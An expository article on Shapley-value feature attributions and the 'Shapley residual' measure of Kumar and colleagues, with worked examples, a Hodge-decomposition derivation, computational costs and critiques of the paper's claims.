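# Shapley Residuals and the Limits of Shapley-Value Explanations

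## How Shapley values explain a prediction, and why the authors doubted them

Shapley values divide a total among the parties who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley introduced them to game theory in 1953, and data scientists now use them to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. The total is the prediction, the parties are the model's input variables (called features), and each feature's share is a positive or negative number. For example, a bank might find that an applicant's income added 12 points to her credit score and her age subtracted 3. Gnasso (2026) writes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that Shapley values have become "a default tool" for this purpose.

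One number per feature leaves little room for what features do in combination. I. Elizabeth Kumar, Carlos Scheidegger, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler set out to measure the loss in *Shapley Residuals*, a paper in the 2021 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They attach to each Shapley value a residual, which measures how much the feature's effect varies with the other features present, and they offer it as a warning to practitioners against reading too much into the explanation. The four had presented an earlier version in 2020 at a workshop of ICML, another machine-learning conference; its abstract lacks the sentence about a warning. (The NeurIPS listing prints the first author's name as Indra Kumar.)

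### Games and shares

Let N be the set of a model's n features. A game is a rule v that gives a number v(S) to every set S of features, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty set. The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i is added. This change usually depends on S. For example, income might add 10 points to a score when nothing else is known but only 4 when the applicant's occupation is already known, so it is unclear which number to report.

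Shapley's answer was to average. Let the features join one at a time in a random order, note what i adds at the moment it joins, and take the mean over all n! orders:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, it is one half whether i comes first or second.

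The appeal of the formula comes from four axioms, which no other rule satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, gives the short proof of uniqueness. For any group T of features, consider the game that has value 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise, called a unanimity game. Features outside T are dummies and get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they must split the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity fixes the shares in every game. The proof also shows that Shapley values divide a joint effect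 equally among the features involved, adding one part to each feature's total.

### From a prediction to a game

A model can only run on a full set of inputs, so computing v(S) requires a convention for handling the features outside S. The usual convention is to fix the features in S at their values in x, the case being explained, and average the prediction over the other features. Subtracting the model's average prediction makes v(∅) equal to 0. By efficiency, the Shapley values then add up to the difference between the prediction for x and the average prediction.

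There are two common ways to average. In the interventional game, the missing features come from their distribution in the data without regard to the values fixed in S. In the conditional game, they come from their distribution given those values. Before the baseline is subtracted,

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

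where S̄ is the set of missing features. The interventional game does not scramble everything: as Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, point out, it preserves dependence among the missing features and breaks only their link to the fixed ones. When all features are independent, the two games are identical.

When features are correlated, the two games can give different answers, as a small example shows. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are standard normal with correlation α, and consider the prediction at (1, 1). In the interventional game, x₂ gets 0 because the model does not use it. In the conditional game, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to α. The second feature therefore contributes α if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is α/2, and x₁ gets 1 − α/2. Whether x₂ should get any credit depends on the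 purpose of the explanation. The α/2 may be just what someone looking for a proxy for race in a lending model needs, but it is a nuisance to someone debugging the code.

The best-known methods in this family are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then assumed independent features to make the computation manageable. Their algorithm KernelSHAP recovers Shapley values by a weighted linear regression over sets of features, and because of that assumption it computes the interventional game in practice. Researchers still disagree about which game is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most used software packages take the interventional game, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation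 Models* (2026) calls the conditional one standard. Gnasso, who works with the conditional game, grants that the choice is "not a settled matter" and treats the two as answers to different questions, which seems right.

### A zero that hides an effect

Neither choice of game removes the difficulty that Kumar and colleagues put at the front of the 2021 paper. Their example is an algorithm that decides university admissions from gender g and department d alone, with the score

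$$f(g,d)=g+d-2dg.$$

Here g is −1 for a man and 1 for anyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The algorithm admits applicants who score above 0. Suppose that g and d are independent and each has mean 0. There are then four equally common kinds of applicant:

| g | d | Score | Decision | Shapley value of gender | Shapley value of department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | reject | 0 | 0 |
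| −1 | 1 | 2 | admit | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | admit | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | reject | −2 | −2 |

Gender (g) determines every admission decision. The first department admits only men, the second admits everyone except men, and changing g reverses the decision in both.

We can now use Shapley values to explain the rejection of the applicant at (1, 1). The four scores average to 0, so v(∅) = 0 and there is nothing to subtract. Fixing g = 1 leaves the scores 0 and 2, which average to 1, so v({g}) = 1. Likewise, v({d}) = 1. With both features fixed, the score is f(1, 1) = 0, so v({g, d}) = 0. Gender adds 1 if it joins first and 0 − 1 = −1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the mean, 0. Department's Shapley value is 0 for the same reason. In terms of unanimity games, each feature has an individual effect of +1 and the pair has a joint effect of −2. Each feature receives half of the joint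 effect, −1, which cancels its individual effect.

A defender of the method could reply that there was nothing to explain. Shapley values divide the gap between a prediction and the average, and this applicant's score is the average. But the second row of the table blocks that reply. A man who applies to the first department scores 2, well above average, and the explanation credits all of it to the department and none to his gender, though the same department would have turned him away had he not been a man. (His gender adds −1 if it joins first and +1 if it joins second.)

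The arithmetic is correct. The dummy axiom says that a feature with no effect gets 0, and users are tempted to infer the converse, that a feature with a value of 0 has no effect. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a zero Shapley value does not imply a zero contribution, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Discussing Shapley values built on causal interventions, they write that they know of no work establishing that cancellation is frequent in applications. The admissions example doesn't establish how often the failure happens either. It uses a model built to produce the failure, so it proves only that the failure is possible.

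### The critique of 2020

The residual grew out of a broader critique by the same four authors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), presented at the main ICML conference, argued that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Part of the argument concerns the choice between the two games, which the authors call a catch-22.

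The conditional game requires an estimate of how the features behave given every possible subset of them, 2ⁿ distributions in all. Estimates of this kind are fragile: Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the resulting attributions highly sensitive to sparse data. Even with perfect estimates, Kumar and colleagues showed, the answer depends on which features one chooses to count. Suppose a dataset has features A and B, and someone adds C, an exact copy of B. On any real case the model's predictions stay the same. Yet A used to join before B in half of all orders, and now it joins before both B and C in only a third of them:

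$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,\Delta(A,\varnothing)+\tfrac12\,\Delta(A,B)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\phi_A=\tfrac13\,\Delta(A,\varnothing)+\tfrac23\,\Delta(A,B),$$

where Δ(A, S) is the marginal contribution of A to S. If A and B contribute independently, the two Δ terms are equal and A keeps its share, while B and C split what B had. If they interact, everything moves. Take a prediction of 6 that depends wholly on the combination, so that v is 0 until A and B (or its copy) are both present. With two features each gets 3. With the copy included, A gets 4 and B and C get 1 each. If B is a protected attribute and C a harmless-looking stand-in for it, two auditors of what is effectively the same model could report different figures for B simply because one of them left C off the list.

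Frye and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses causal knowledge. They average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a redundant copy that is known to be an effect gets no credit. This gives up the symmetry axiom. It also makes the explanation depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

The interventional game avoids the problem with proxies but evaluates the model on inputs that could not occur. For example, a model might have features x₁, x₂ and an engineered feature x₃ = x₁x₂. To find the value of {1, 2} for a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, one holds those two features fixed and draws x₃ from the whole dataset, and almost none of the draws will be 6. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them are unreliable, but they still enter the average. Slack and colleagues, whom the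 critique cites, exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanation does not reveal the discrimination.

The rest of the mathematical case applies to both games, since it holds even for independent features. It starts from additivity, the part of the linearity axiom that requires the shares of a sum of two games to be the sums of the shares. Without additivity, the Shapley value is no longer the only rule that satisfies the axioms. Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom also allow a rule that gives every dummy feature 0 and divides the total equally among the others. That rule would suit a linear model poorly, because the other features would get equal shares whatever their coefficients. The Shapley value handles linear models well. With independent features, it gives feature i βᵢ(xᵢ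 − E[Xᵢ]), the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean.

For a product, however, the Shapley value behaves like the rejected rule. Let f(x) = x₁x₂⋯xₙ with independent features of mean 0. If any feature is missing, averaging over it multiplies the product by 0. So v(S) = 0 for every set except the full one, and each feature gets an equal share, f(x)/n, whatever its value. At the point (100, 0.1, 0.5) the prediction is 5 and each feature gets 5/3, although raising the first feature by 1 moves the prediction to 5.05 and raising the second by 1 moves it to 55.

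How serious this problem is depends on what the reader takes the shares to mean. The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, because no factor has any effect on average without the others. Sarpong and Commey present an even split of the product x₁x₂ as valid relative to its baseline. Kumar and colleagues object to using the values to judge which change in the data would move the prediction most, and the product model is a fair counterexample to that use. Statisticians have raised a related doubt about efficiency, the requirement that shares add up. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) argue that it is unclear why importance should be additive when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) cites the 2020 critique for the same concern.

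The critique also questioned whether people want explanations that divide credit, drawing partly on studies of data scientists who misread SHAP output. People tend to ask why one thing happened rather than another. A rejected applicant wants to know why she was rejected rather than admitted, but Shapley values explain why her score differs from the average, which may not be the score of any actual applicant.

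These arguments used simple, readable models to show what can go wrong. Someone with a real model sees only the list of Shapley values. Three Shapley values of 2 could come from the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (2, 2, 2), where every feature adds 2 regardless of the others and the list describes the game completely. They could also come from the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3), where no feature adds anything until the other two are present. The 2020 paper gave no way to tell such cases apart, so it left open how much information a given Shapley value omits.

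## How the residual is defined and computed

A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions, so it does not show how much they vary. To recover that variation, Kumar and colleagues use the individual contributions, assigning each one to an edge of a cube.

### The hypercube and its gradients

The sets of features form a graph, with one corner for each set and an edge between two corners whenever adding a single feature turns one set into the other. Two features give a square, three give a cube, and n give a hypercube with 2ⁿ corners and n·2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. Each edge points from the smaller set to the larger.

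A game assigns a number to each corner. Its gradient, ∇v, assigns each edge the value at its end minus the value at its start, which is a marginal contribution. The partial gradient of feature i, ∇ᵢv, equals ∇v on the edges where i joins and 0 on all the others. The partial gradients of all the features sum to ∇v.

In the admissions example, the rejected applicant's game has the value 0 with no features, 1 with gender (g) alone, 1 with department (d) alone and 0 with both. If the edges are ordered ∅ → {g}, {d} → {g,d}, ∅ → {d}, {g} → {g,d}, the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) and gender's partial gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0).

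Most lists of edge numbers are not the gradient of any game. A game's gradient adds up to the same total along every path between two corners, because the intermediate values cancel. Gender's partial gradient has different totals along the two paths from the empty set to the full set. The path through {g} gives 1 + 0 = 1, and the path through {d} gives 0 − 1 = −1. These totals are gender's contributions in the two possible orders, and they differ because gender's effect depends on whether department is already known.

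A game is called inessential if no feature has this dependence. Each feature then adds a fixed amount, so v(S) is the sum of v({i}) over the members of S. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game*, proved that a game is inessential exactly when every partial gradient is the gradient of some game. Suppose ∇ᵢv is the gradient of a game u. Then u changes only when i joins, so it must change by the same amount whichever features are already present. That amount is i's marginal contribution to v, which is therefore constant. Conversely, if i always adds the same amount a, then ∇ᵢv is the gradient of the game that equals a on sets containing i and 0 on all other sets.

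### Stern and Tettenhorst's decomposition

When ∇ᵢv is not a gradient, one can still look for the gradient closest to it. Stern and Tettenhorst did this with the Hodge decomposition, which W. V. D. Hodge developed for curved spaces but which requires only linear algebra on a graph. The numbers on the graph's edges form a vector, whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Two such vectors are perpendicular if the products of their matching entries add up to 0. Every such vector can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a gradient and a vector perpendicular to all gradients.

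In the perpendicular part, the numbers on the edges entering each corner have the same total as the numbers on the edges leaving it, like water circulating through closed pipes. The only such pattern on a square, up to scale, is a flow around the loop from ∅ to {g} to {g,d} to {d} and back to ∅. In the edge order above, it is (1, −1, −1, 1), with minus signs where the loop runs against an edge's direction. A cube has 12 edges and 7 independent gradients, which leaves 5 independent circulations.

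Let vᵢ be the game whose gradient is the gradient part of ∇ᵢv. Fixing vᵢ(∅) = 0 makes it unique. Stern and Tettenhorst call it the component game of i, and it solves a least-squares problem:

$$v_i=\underset{u:\;u(\varnothing)=0}{\arg\min}\;\bigl\|\nabla u-\nabla_i v\bigr\|^2 .$$

Their main theorem is that the component games add up to v, and that the Shapley value of i is vᵢ(N), the value of i's component game at the full set.

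The first half holds because projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, and a gradient projects to itself. The partial gradients add up to ∇v, so the gradients of the component games do too. Two games with the same gradient differ by a constant, which is 0 here because all the games are 0 at the empty set.

Stern and Tettenhorst prove the second half of the theorem by checking Shapley's axioms. Efficiency is the first half evaluated at the full set. A feature that never changes v has a partial gradient of zeros, so its component game is 0 everywhere. Swapping the labels of two features swaps their component games, and the construction is linear. Since only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, vᵢ(N) must be the Shapley value.

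A more direct argument also explains why the perpendicular part never contributes to a Shapley value. Shapley's formula multiplies each marginal contribution by a weight that depends only on how many features are already present. Assigned to all the edges of the hypercube, these weights form the gradient of a game whose value depends only on the size of the set. The perpendicular part is at right angles to every gradient, including this one, so its weighted sum is 0.

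Kleinberg and Weiss had already expressed Shapley values through projections onto inessential games in 1986, and Candogan and colleagues applied the Hodge decomposition to non-cooperative games in 2011. Stern and Tettenhorst's contribution was to project the values on the edges, one feature at a time, whereas related least-squares methods had projected the values on the corners.

The component game also has values at sets smaller than N, which are harder to interpret. Lim (2021), in *A Hodge Theoretic Extension of Shapley Axioms*, interprets them using a random walk that starts with no features. Each step picks one of the n features at random, adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present. Whenever i is added or removed, i is credited with the change in v. The walk stops when it first reaches the set S, and the expected total credit to i is vᵢ(S). When S is the full set, this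 equals the Shapley value, even though Shapley's random orders only add features.

### The residual

Kumar and colleagues define the Shapley residual of feature i as what the projection leaves over:

$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i .$$

The residual for feature i has one entry for every edge of the hypercube, including edges where a feature other than i is added. Its entries are all 0 exactly when i adds the same amount to every set of other features.

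For gender in the admissions example, the calculation takes one line. Multiplying (1, −1, 0, 0) entry by entry with the loop (1, −1, −1, 1) and adding gives 2, the loop's squared length is 4, and so the residual is 2/4 of the loop:

| Edge | Partial gradient of gender | Gradient of its component game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ → {g} | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| {d} → {g,d} | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| ∅ → {d} | 0 | ½ | −½ |
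| {g} → {g,d} | 0 | −½ | ½ |

The third column, followed from the empty set, gives gender's component game as ½ at {g}, ½ at {d} and 0 at {g,d}. The value at {g,d} is gender's Shapley value. The residual has length 1.

A residual's length depends on the units of the prediction, so the experiments in the 2021 paper use a scaled norm. Kumar and colleagues describe it as the residual's norm divided by "the norm of the discrete gradient vector", which could mean the full gradient or the feature's partial gradient. For gender, the partial gradient has length √2, which gives a scaled norm of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, while the full gradient has length 2, which gives 0.5. All scaled norms below use the partial gradient. Because the two parts of ∇ᵢv are perpendicular, their squared lengths add, so the square of the scaled norm is the fraction of the partial gradient's squared length that no game's gradient can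 reproduce. For gender, this fraction is one half.

The same steps give a rule for any game with two features. Feature 1 adds a = v(1) when it joins first and b = v(12) − v(2) when it joins second, so its partial gradient is (a, b, 0, 0) and its residual is (a − b)/4 times the loop. Hence

$$\|r_1\|=\tfrac12\,|a-b|=\tfrac12\,\bigl|v(12)-v(1)-v(2)\bigr|,\qquad \frac{\|r_1\|}{\|\nabla_1 v\|}=\frac{|a-b|}{2\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\le\frac1{\sqrt2}.$$

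The residual's norm is half the size of the joint effect and is the same for both features. The scaled norm reaches its maximum of 0.71 only when the two contributions cancel exactly (b = −a). The admissions example therefore has the largest scaled norm possible in a two-feature game. A pure joint effect, where neither feature has an effect alone (a = 0), gives a scaled norm of 0.5.

### Two models with the same Shapley values

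Kumar and colleagues illustrate the measure with two models of three independent standard normal features,

$$f_1=x_1+x_2+x_3,\qquad f_2=x_1+2x_2x_3,$$

both explained at (1, 1, 1). Both predictions are 3, both averages are 0, and all six Shapley values are 1. Yet raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first prediction and 2 to the second.

In f₁, every feature adds 1 to every set, so all the residuals are 0. In f₂, x₁ still adds 1 to every set. But fixing x₂ = 1 while x₃ is unknown leaves the average of 2x₂x₃ at 0, so x₂ adds 0 to sets without x₃ and 2 to sets with it. Its four marginal contributions are 0, 0, 2 and 2.

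The residual of x₂ can be computed on a square instead of the full cube with 12 edges. The game of f₂ is the sum of a game for x₁ and a game for 2x₂x₃, and x₁ has no effect in the second. Lim shows that adding a feature with no effect doesn't change the other features' component games. The cube therefore consists of two copies of the same square, one without x₁ and one with it. On each copy the joint effect is 2, so the two-feature rule gives a norm of 1. Over both copies the norm is √(1² + 1²) = √2.

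| Model and feature | Marginal contributions | Shapley value | Residual norm | Scaled residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, any feature | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂, x₁ | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂, x₂ | 0 without x₃, 2 with it | 1 | √2 | 0.5 |
| f₂, x₃ | 0 without x₂, 2 with it | 1 | √2 | 0.5 |

The residuals distinguish the two models and identify the features of f₂ whose Shapley value of 1 is an average of unequal contributions.

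The glove game, which Stern and Tettenhorst work through in full, is a three-player game whose cube does not split into squares. One player owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a matched pair sells for 1. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Subtracting the gradient of each player's component game from that player's partial gradient gives three residuals of equal length, √(5/12) ≈ 0.65. The scaled norms differ because the owner of the left glove adds 1 to three of the four possible sets of other players, while each owner of a right glove adds 1 to only one. The scaled norm is 0.37 for the owner of the left glove and 0.65 for each owner of a right glove.

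### Residuals of groups

Kumar and colleagues extend the measure to a group of features S by adding the residuals of its members. In f₂ the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are exact opposites, so the residual of the pair {2, 3} is 0. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

The conclusion is correct, but the pair's residual adds nothing to what the residual of x₁ already shows. Summed over all features, the partial gradients give ∇v, and so do the gradients of the component games. The residuals of all the features therefore add up to zero:

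$$\sum_{i\in N} r_i=\nabla v-\nabla v=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_S=-\,r_{N\setminus S}.$$

A group's residual is always the negative of the remaining features' residual. With three features, each pair's residual is therefore the negative of the third feature's. It also follows that the full set has a residual of 0 in every game, and that a game can never have exactly one feature with a non-zero residual.

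A group's residual should be zero when the group does not interact with the features outside it. In symbols, the game is inessential relative to S if

$$v(C)=v(C\cap S)+v(C\setminus S)\quad\text{for every set } C.$$

The definition printed in the 2021 paper is weaker because it requires only that v(C) = v(S) + v(C \ S) for sets C that contain all of S. The two definitions agree when S is a single feature. For larger groups, the printed definition doesn't account for interactions that involve only some of the group's members, so the paper's Proposition 2 fails. Under that proposition, a game is inessential relative to S exactly when the group's partial gradient is a gradient.

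Three features are enough for a counterexample. Let v({a, c}) = 1, let every other set have the value 0, and take S = {a, b}. The only sets containing S are {a, b} and {a, b, c}. Both have the value 0, as does {c}, so the game meets the printed definition. But c adds 1 when it joins a alone and 0 in every other case, so its residual is not zero. The residual of {a, b} is the negative of c's residual, so it is not zero either.

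The proposition holds under the stronger condition. Suppose the group's partial gradient is the gradient of a game u. Then u changes only when members of S join, so u(C) = u(C ∩ S). The difference v − u changes only when other features join, so its value at C equals its value at C \ S, which is v(C \ S) because u is 0 there. On subsets of S the difference is 0, so u(C ∩ S) = v(C ∩ S). Adding u and v − u gives v(C) = v(C ∩ S) + v(C \ S), which is the condition. Conversely, if the condition holds, the game u(C) = v(C ∩ S) has the required gradient.

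### Computing residuals

The paper's Algorithm 1 follows the definition directly. For feature i:

1. Compute the partial gradient ∇ᵢv from the values of the game.
2. Find the game vᵢ whose gradient is closest to it, by least squares.
3. Subtract ∇vᵢ from ∇ᵢv to get the residual.
4. Read off the Shapley value as vᵢ(N) − vᵢ(∅).

The solver does not need to enforce vᵢ(∅) = 0, because adding a constant to a game does not change its gradient and the subtraction in the last step makes the condition hold. The residuals sum to zero, so the last feature's residual can be computed from the others without another solve.

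Step 2 amounts to one linear equation per corner. Stern and Tettenhorst write the system with the graph Laplacian, a matrix that compares each corner with its neighbours. Written out, it is

$$n\,v_i(S)-\sum_{T\sim S}v_i(T)=v(S)-v(S'),$$

where the sum runs over the n neighbours of S, and S′ is S with feature i added if it was absent or removed if it was present. At the corner {d} of the admissions square, for example, gender's component game gives 2·½ − 0 − 0 = 1, which matches v({d}) − v({g,d}) = 1 − 0.

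Stern and Tettenhorst also derive an explicit formula for vᵢ(S), a weighted sum of i's marginal contributions in which each weight depends on the contribution's distance from S and from the empty set. But it requires summing 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each of the 2ⁿ subsets S. Kumar and colleagues instead use LSQR, an iterative least-squares solver that Paige and Saunders published in 1982. Each iteration multiplies vectors by the gradient matrix and its transpose, which takes less work because each row of the matrix has just two non-zero entries, one for each end of an edge. The matrix is also well-conditioned, so LSQR needs few iterations.

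The solver does not reduce the number of feature sets, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Standard SHAP software evaluates only some of the sets, but Kumar and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, there is no bound on how far the resulting estimates can be from the true Shapley values. They therefore compute v for every set. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and if each value averages the model over 50 rows of data, explaining a single prediction takes about 52 million runs of the model.

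Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, where the vector representing the game has a million to a billion entries, one for each corner of the hypercube. A residual has one entry for each edge, so it is 10 times as long as the game's vector at 20 features and 15 times as long at 30. At 30 features, one feature's residual has about 16 billion entries and takes up roughly 129 gigabytes in double precision. The paper leaves for future work a faster way to check whether a particular residual is zero.

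## What a residual shows and what it misses

Kumar and colleagues claim that a feature's Shapley value deserves scepticism when its residual is large, because the importance "is not just due to the variable acting by itself". They also claim that a small residual means most of the feature's effect comes from the feature acting independently.

As statements about the game, both claims are right, and a short argument makes them exact. Let a be the marginal contribution of feature i to some set S, and let b be its contribution once another feature j has joined S. These two contributions lie on opposite sides of a square in the hypercube. Going once around the square, the entries of i's partial gradient add up to a − b, while the entries of any gradient add up to 0. The whole of a − b therefore comes from the residual's entries on four edges, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

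$$|a-b|\le 2\,\|r_i\|.$$

Adding one other feature can change feature i's contribution by at most twice the length of i's residual. It is harder to tell what this implies about the model or about the effect of changing the feature's value, and many people read an explanation as describing that effect.

### Interaction in the model, dependence in the data

Two lemmas in the 2021 paper link the game to the model. Both concern a model in which feature i contributes separately from the rest, so that f(x) = g(xᵢ) + h(the other features), where g and h can be any functions.

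Lemma 1 states that in the interventional game such a feature has a residual of 0. Fixing feature i replaces the average of g with its actual value. It leaves the average of h alone, because the interventional game draws the missing features without regard to the fixed ones. So i adds the same amount to every set:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S\cup\{i\})-v_{\text{int}}(S)=g(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g(X_i)].$$

Kumar and colleagues state the lemma for groups of features. It holds even under the stronger definition of a group's independence given earlier, because the group's part of the model shares no features with the rest. It also holds for estimates from a finite sample if the software averages over the same background rows for every set, because the cancellation is then exact.

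A non-zero interventional residual therefore proves that the model combines the feature with others. But the combination may matter only for inputs that never occur. Suppose a dataset contains the same standard normal feature twice, so x₁ = x₂ in every row, and the model is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)². On real data the square is always 0, but the interventional game pairs x₁ = 1 with other values of x₂. At (1, 1), each feature therefore adds 3 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second. Each residual has length 2, entirely because of the squared term, which never affects a real prediction.

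Lemma 2 gives the same result for the conditional game, but it also assumes that feature i is independent of the others. Without independence, learning xᵢ changes what one expects of the other features, and so changes the average of h by an amount that depends on which of those features are already known.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the model x₁ + 3x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation α, explained at (1, 1). Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected value of x₂ from 0 to α. In the conditional game, then, v({1}) = 1 + 3α, v({2}) = 3 + α and v({1,2}) = 4. The joint effect is −4α, and the two-feature rule gives each residual half that size:

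| Game | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ | Norm of each residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 + α | 3 − α | 2\|α\| |

With α = 0.9, the conditional Shapley values are 1.9 and 2.1, almost equal, although a change in x₂ moves the prediction three times as far as the same change in x₁. The residual norm of 1.8 is a useful sign that these values should not be read as effects. In the interventional game, the values can be read as effects, and the residuals are 0.

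A user who sees a non-zero residual must therefore know which game produced it. *Shapley Sets* (2023) explains that features may interact in the data, in the model or in both, and that the choice of game determines which kind of interaction the Shapley value divides among the features. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, imagine a court using a model that predicts reoffending from a convict's record alone, in a population where record and race are associated. They argue that the convict should get an explanation that credits only the record, which shows that the model has no racial bias. The interventional game gives that explanation, with residuals of 0. The conditional game would also credit race, as it did the unused feature in the first section's example, where both residuals have length |α|/2.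 Michiels and colleagues then apply the same formula in a hospital, replacing the record with a high heart rate and race with obesity. There they prefer the conditional game, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

Unlike an interventional residual, a conditional residual can reflect dependence in the data as well as interaction in the model. When the features are independent, the conditional and interventional games are the same, so any nonzero conditional residual comes from the model. The effects of interaction and dependence can also cancel. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.5, each feature adds 1.5 in either order, so the conditional residuals are 0 even though the model contains an interaction and the features are correlated.

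The conditional residuals can also be zero when correlation changes the Shapley values. For the function x₁ + 3x₂, the conditional residuals at input (x₁, x₂) have norm ½|α|·|3x₁ + x₂|, which is 0 at (1, −3) for every α. With α = 0.5, the conditional Shapley values at that input are 2.5 and −10.5, while the interventional values are 1 and −9. Kumar and colleagues write that the conditional residual quantifies how far the Shapley values can be read as effects of an intervention. Their example at (1, 1) supports this claim, but the claim fails at (1, −3).

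### When the residual is zero

Shapley values and residuals from the interventional game can also miss a feature's effect, even when the features are independent. This happens when the model f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ from the previous section is explained at (1, 0, 1) instead of (1, 1, 1). Fixing x₂ at 0 makes the product x₂x₃ equal 0, and so does averaging over x₂. So x₂ adds nothing to any set, and both its Shapley value and its residual are 0. But with x₁ and x₃ held at 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 1 to 3.

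Lemma 1 is not at fault, since it says only that separateness gives a zero residual. The converse is false at a single input. For a product of two independent features, the joint effect is

$$(x_2-\mu_2)(x_3-\mu_3),$$

where μ₂ and μ₃ are the features' means, times whatever coefficient the product has. The interaction vanishes from the game whenever either feature is at its average, however strongly the model combines them. Kumar and colleagues allow for this: they say that x₂ and x₃ in f₂ have non-zero residuals if both features are non-zero for the input in question.

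How much the blind spot matters depends on whether one uses the residual's length or its scaled norm. At (1, 0.01, 1), the residual of x₂ has length 0.014, which looks negligible. The scaled norm is still 0.5, as at (1, 1, 1), because x₂'s contributions are small but just as uneven relative to their size. The scaled norm fails only when x₂ is exactly 0, where it becomes 0 divided by 0.

Checking more inputs also helps. Suppose that feature i has an interventional residual of 0 at every possible input. Then its contribution when it joins last always equals its contribution when it joins first:

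$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_i,x_{-i})]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_i,X_{-i})]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the features except i. Moving the second term to the right writes f as a function of xᵢ plus a function of the others, so the model does keep i separate. One zero is a fact about one prediction, while zeros everywhere are a fact about the model.

A positive Shapley value for an above-average feature does not mean that raising the feature further will raise the prediction. In their 2020 critique, Kumar and colleagues used the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is a single standard normal feature. The average prediction is 0, so a person with x = 1 has a prediction of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. She might try to raise her score by raising x further, but the curve peaks at x = 1, and at x = 2 her score would be 1.

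The residual does not help her. With one feature, the hypercube has one edge, so any number on that edge is the gradient of a game, and the residual is 0 for every model and every input. Models with more features have the same problem, because Lemma 1 does not restrict the shape of g. If a model is a sum of ten curved functions, one for each of ten features, all its interventional residuals are 0.

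If a model separates a feature from the rest, a practitioner can expect a given change in that feature to have the same effect whatever the other features are, but she can't tell the size or even the direction of that effect from the Shapley value. The 2021 paper's claim that she "understands what to expect" when the feature changes is therefore too strong. Residuals record how a feature's contribution varies across sets of other features while the feature itself stays at one value, so they contain no information about its other values.

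### What the length depends on

Intermediate residual values depend on how the edges of the hypercube are weighted, a choice that is left implicit in the definition. Kumar and colleagues measure length by giving every edge the same weight, but Stern and Tettenhorst show that other weights are possible. If the weights treat all players alike, so that an edge's weight depends only on the size of the set it starts from, the component games still add up to v and their values at the full set are still the Shapley values, but their values at other sets can change.

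Stern and Tettenhorst demonstrate this on the glove game, in which player 1 has the only left glove. They first use equal weights, then give the edge from S to S ∪ {i} the weight |S| + 1, so that later arrivals count for more. Their two sets of component games imply the following residuals, each measured with its own weights:

| | Equal weights | Weights \|S\| + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-glove owner's component game at {1} | 0.42 | 0.52 |
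| The same at {2, 3} | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| The same at the full set (Shapley value) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Residual norm, left-glove owner | 0.65 | 0.72 |
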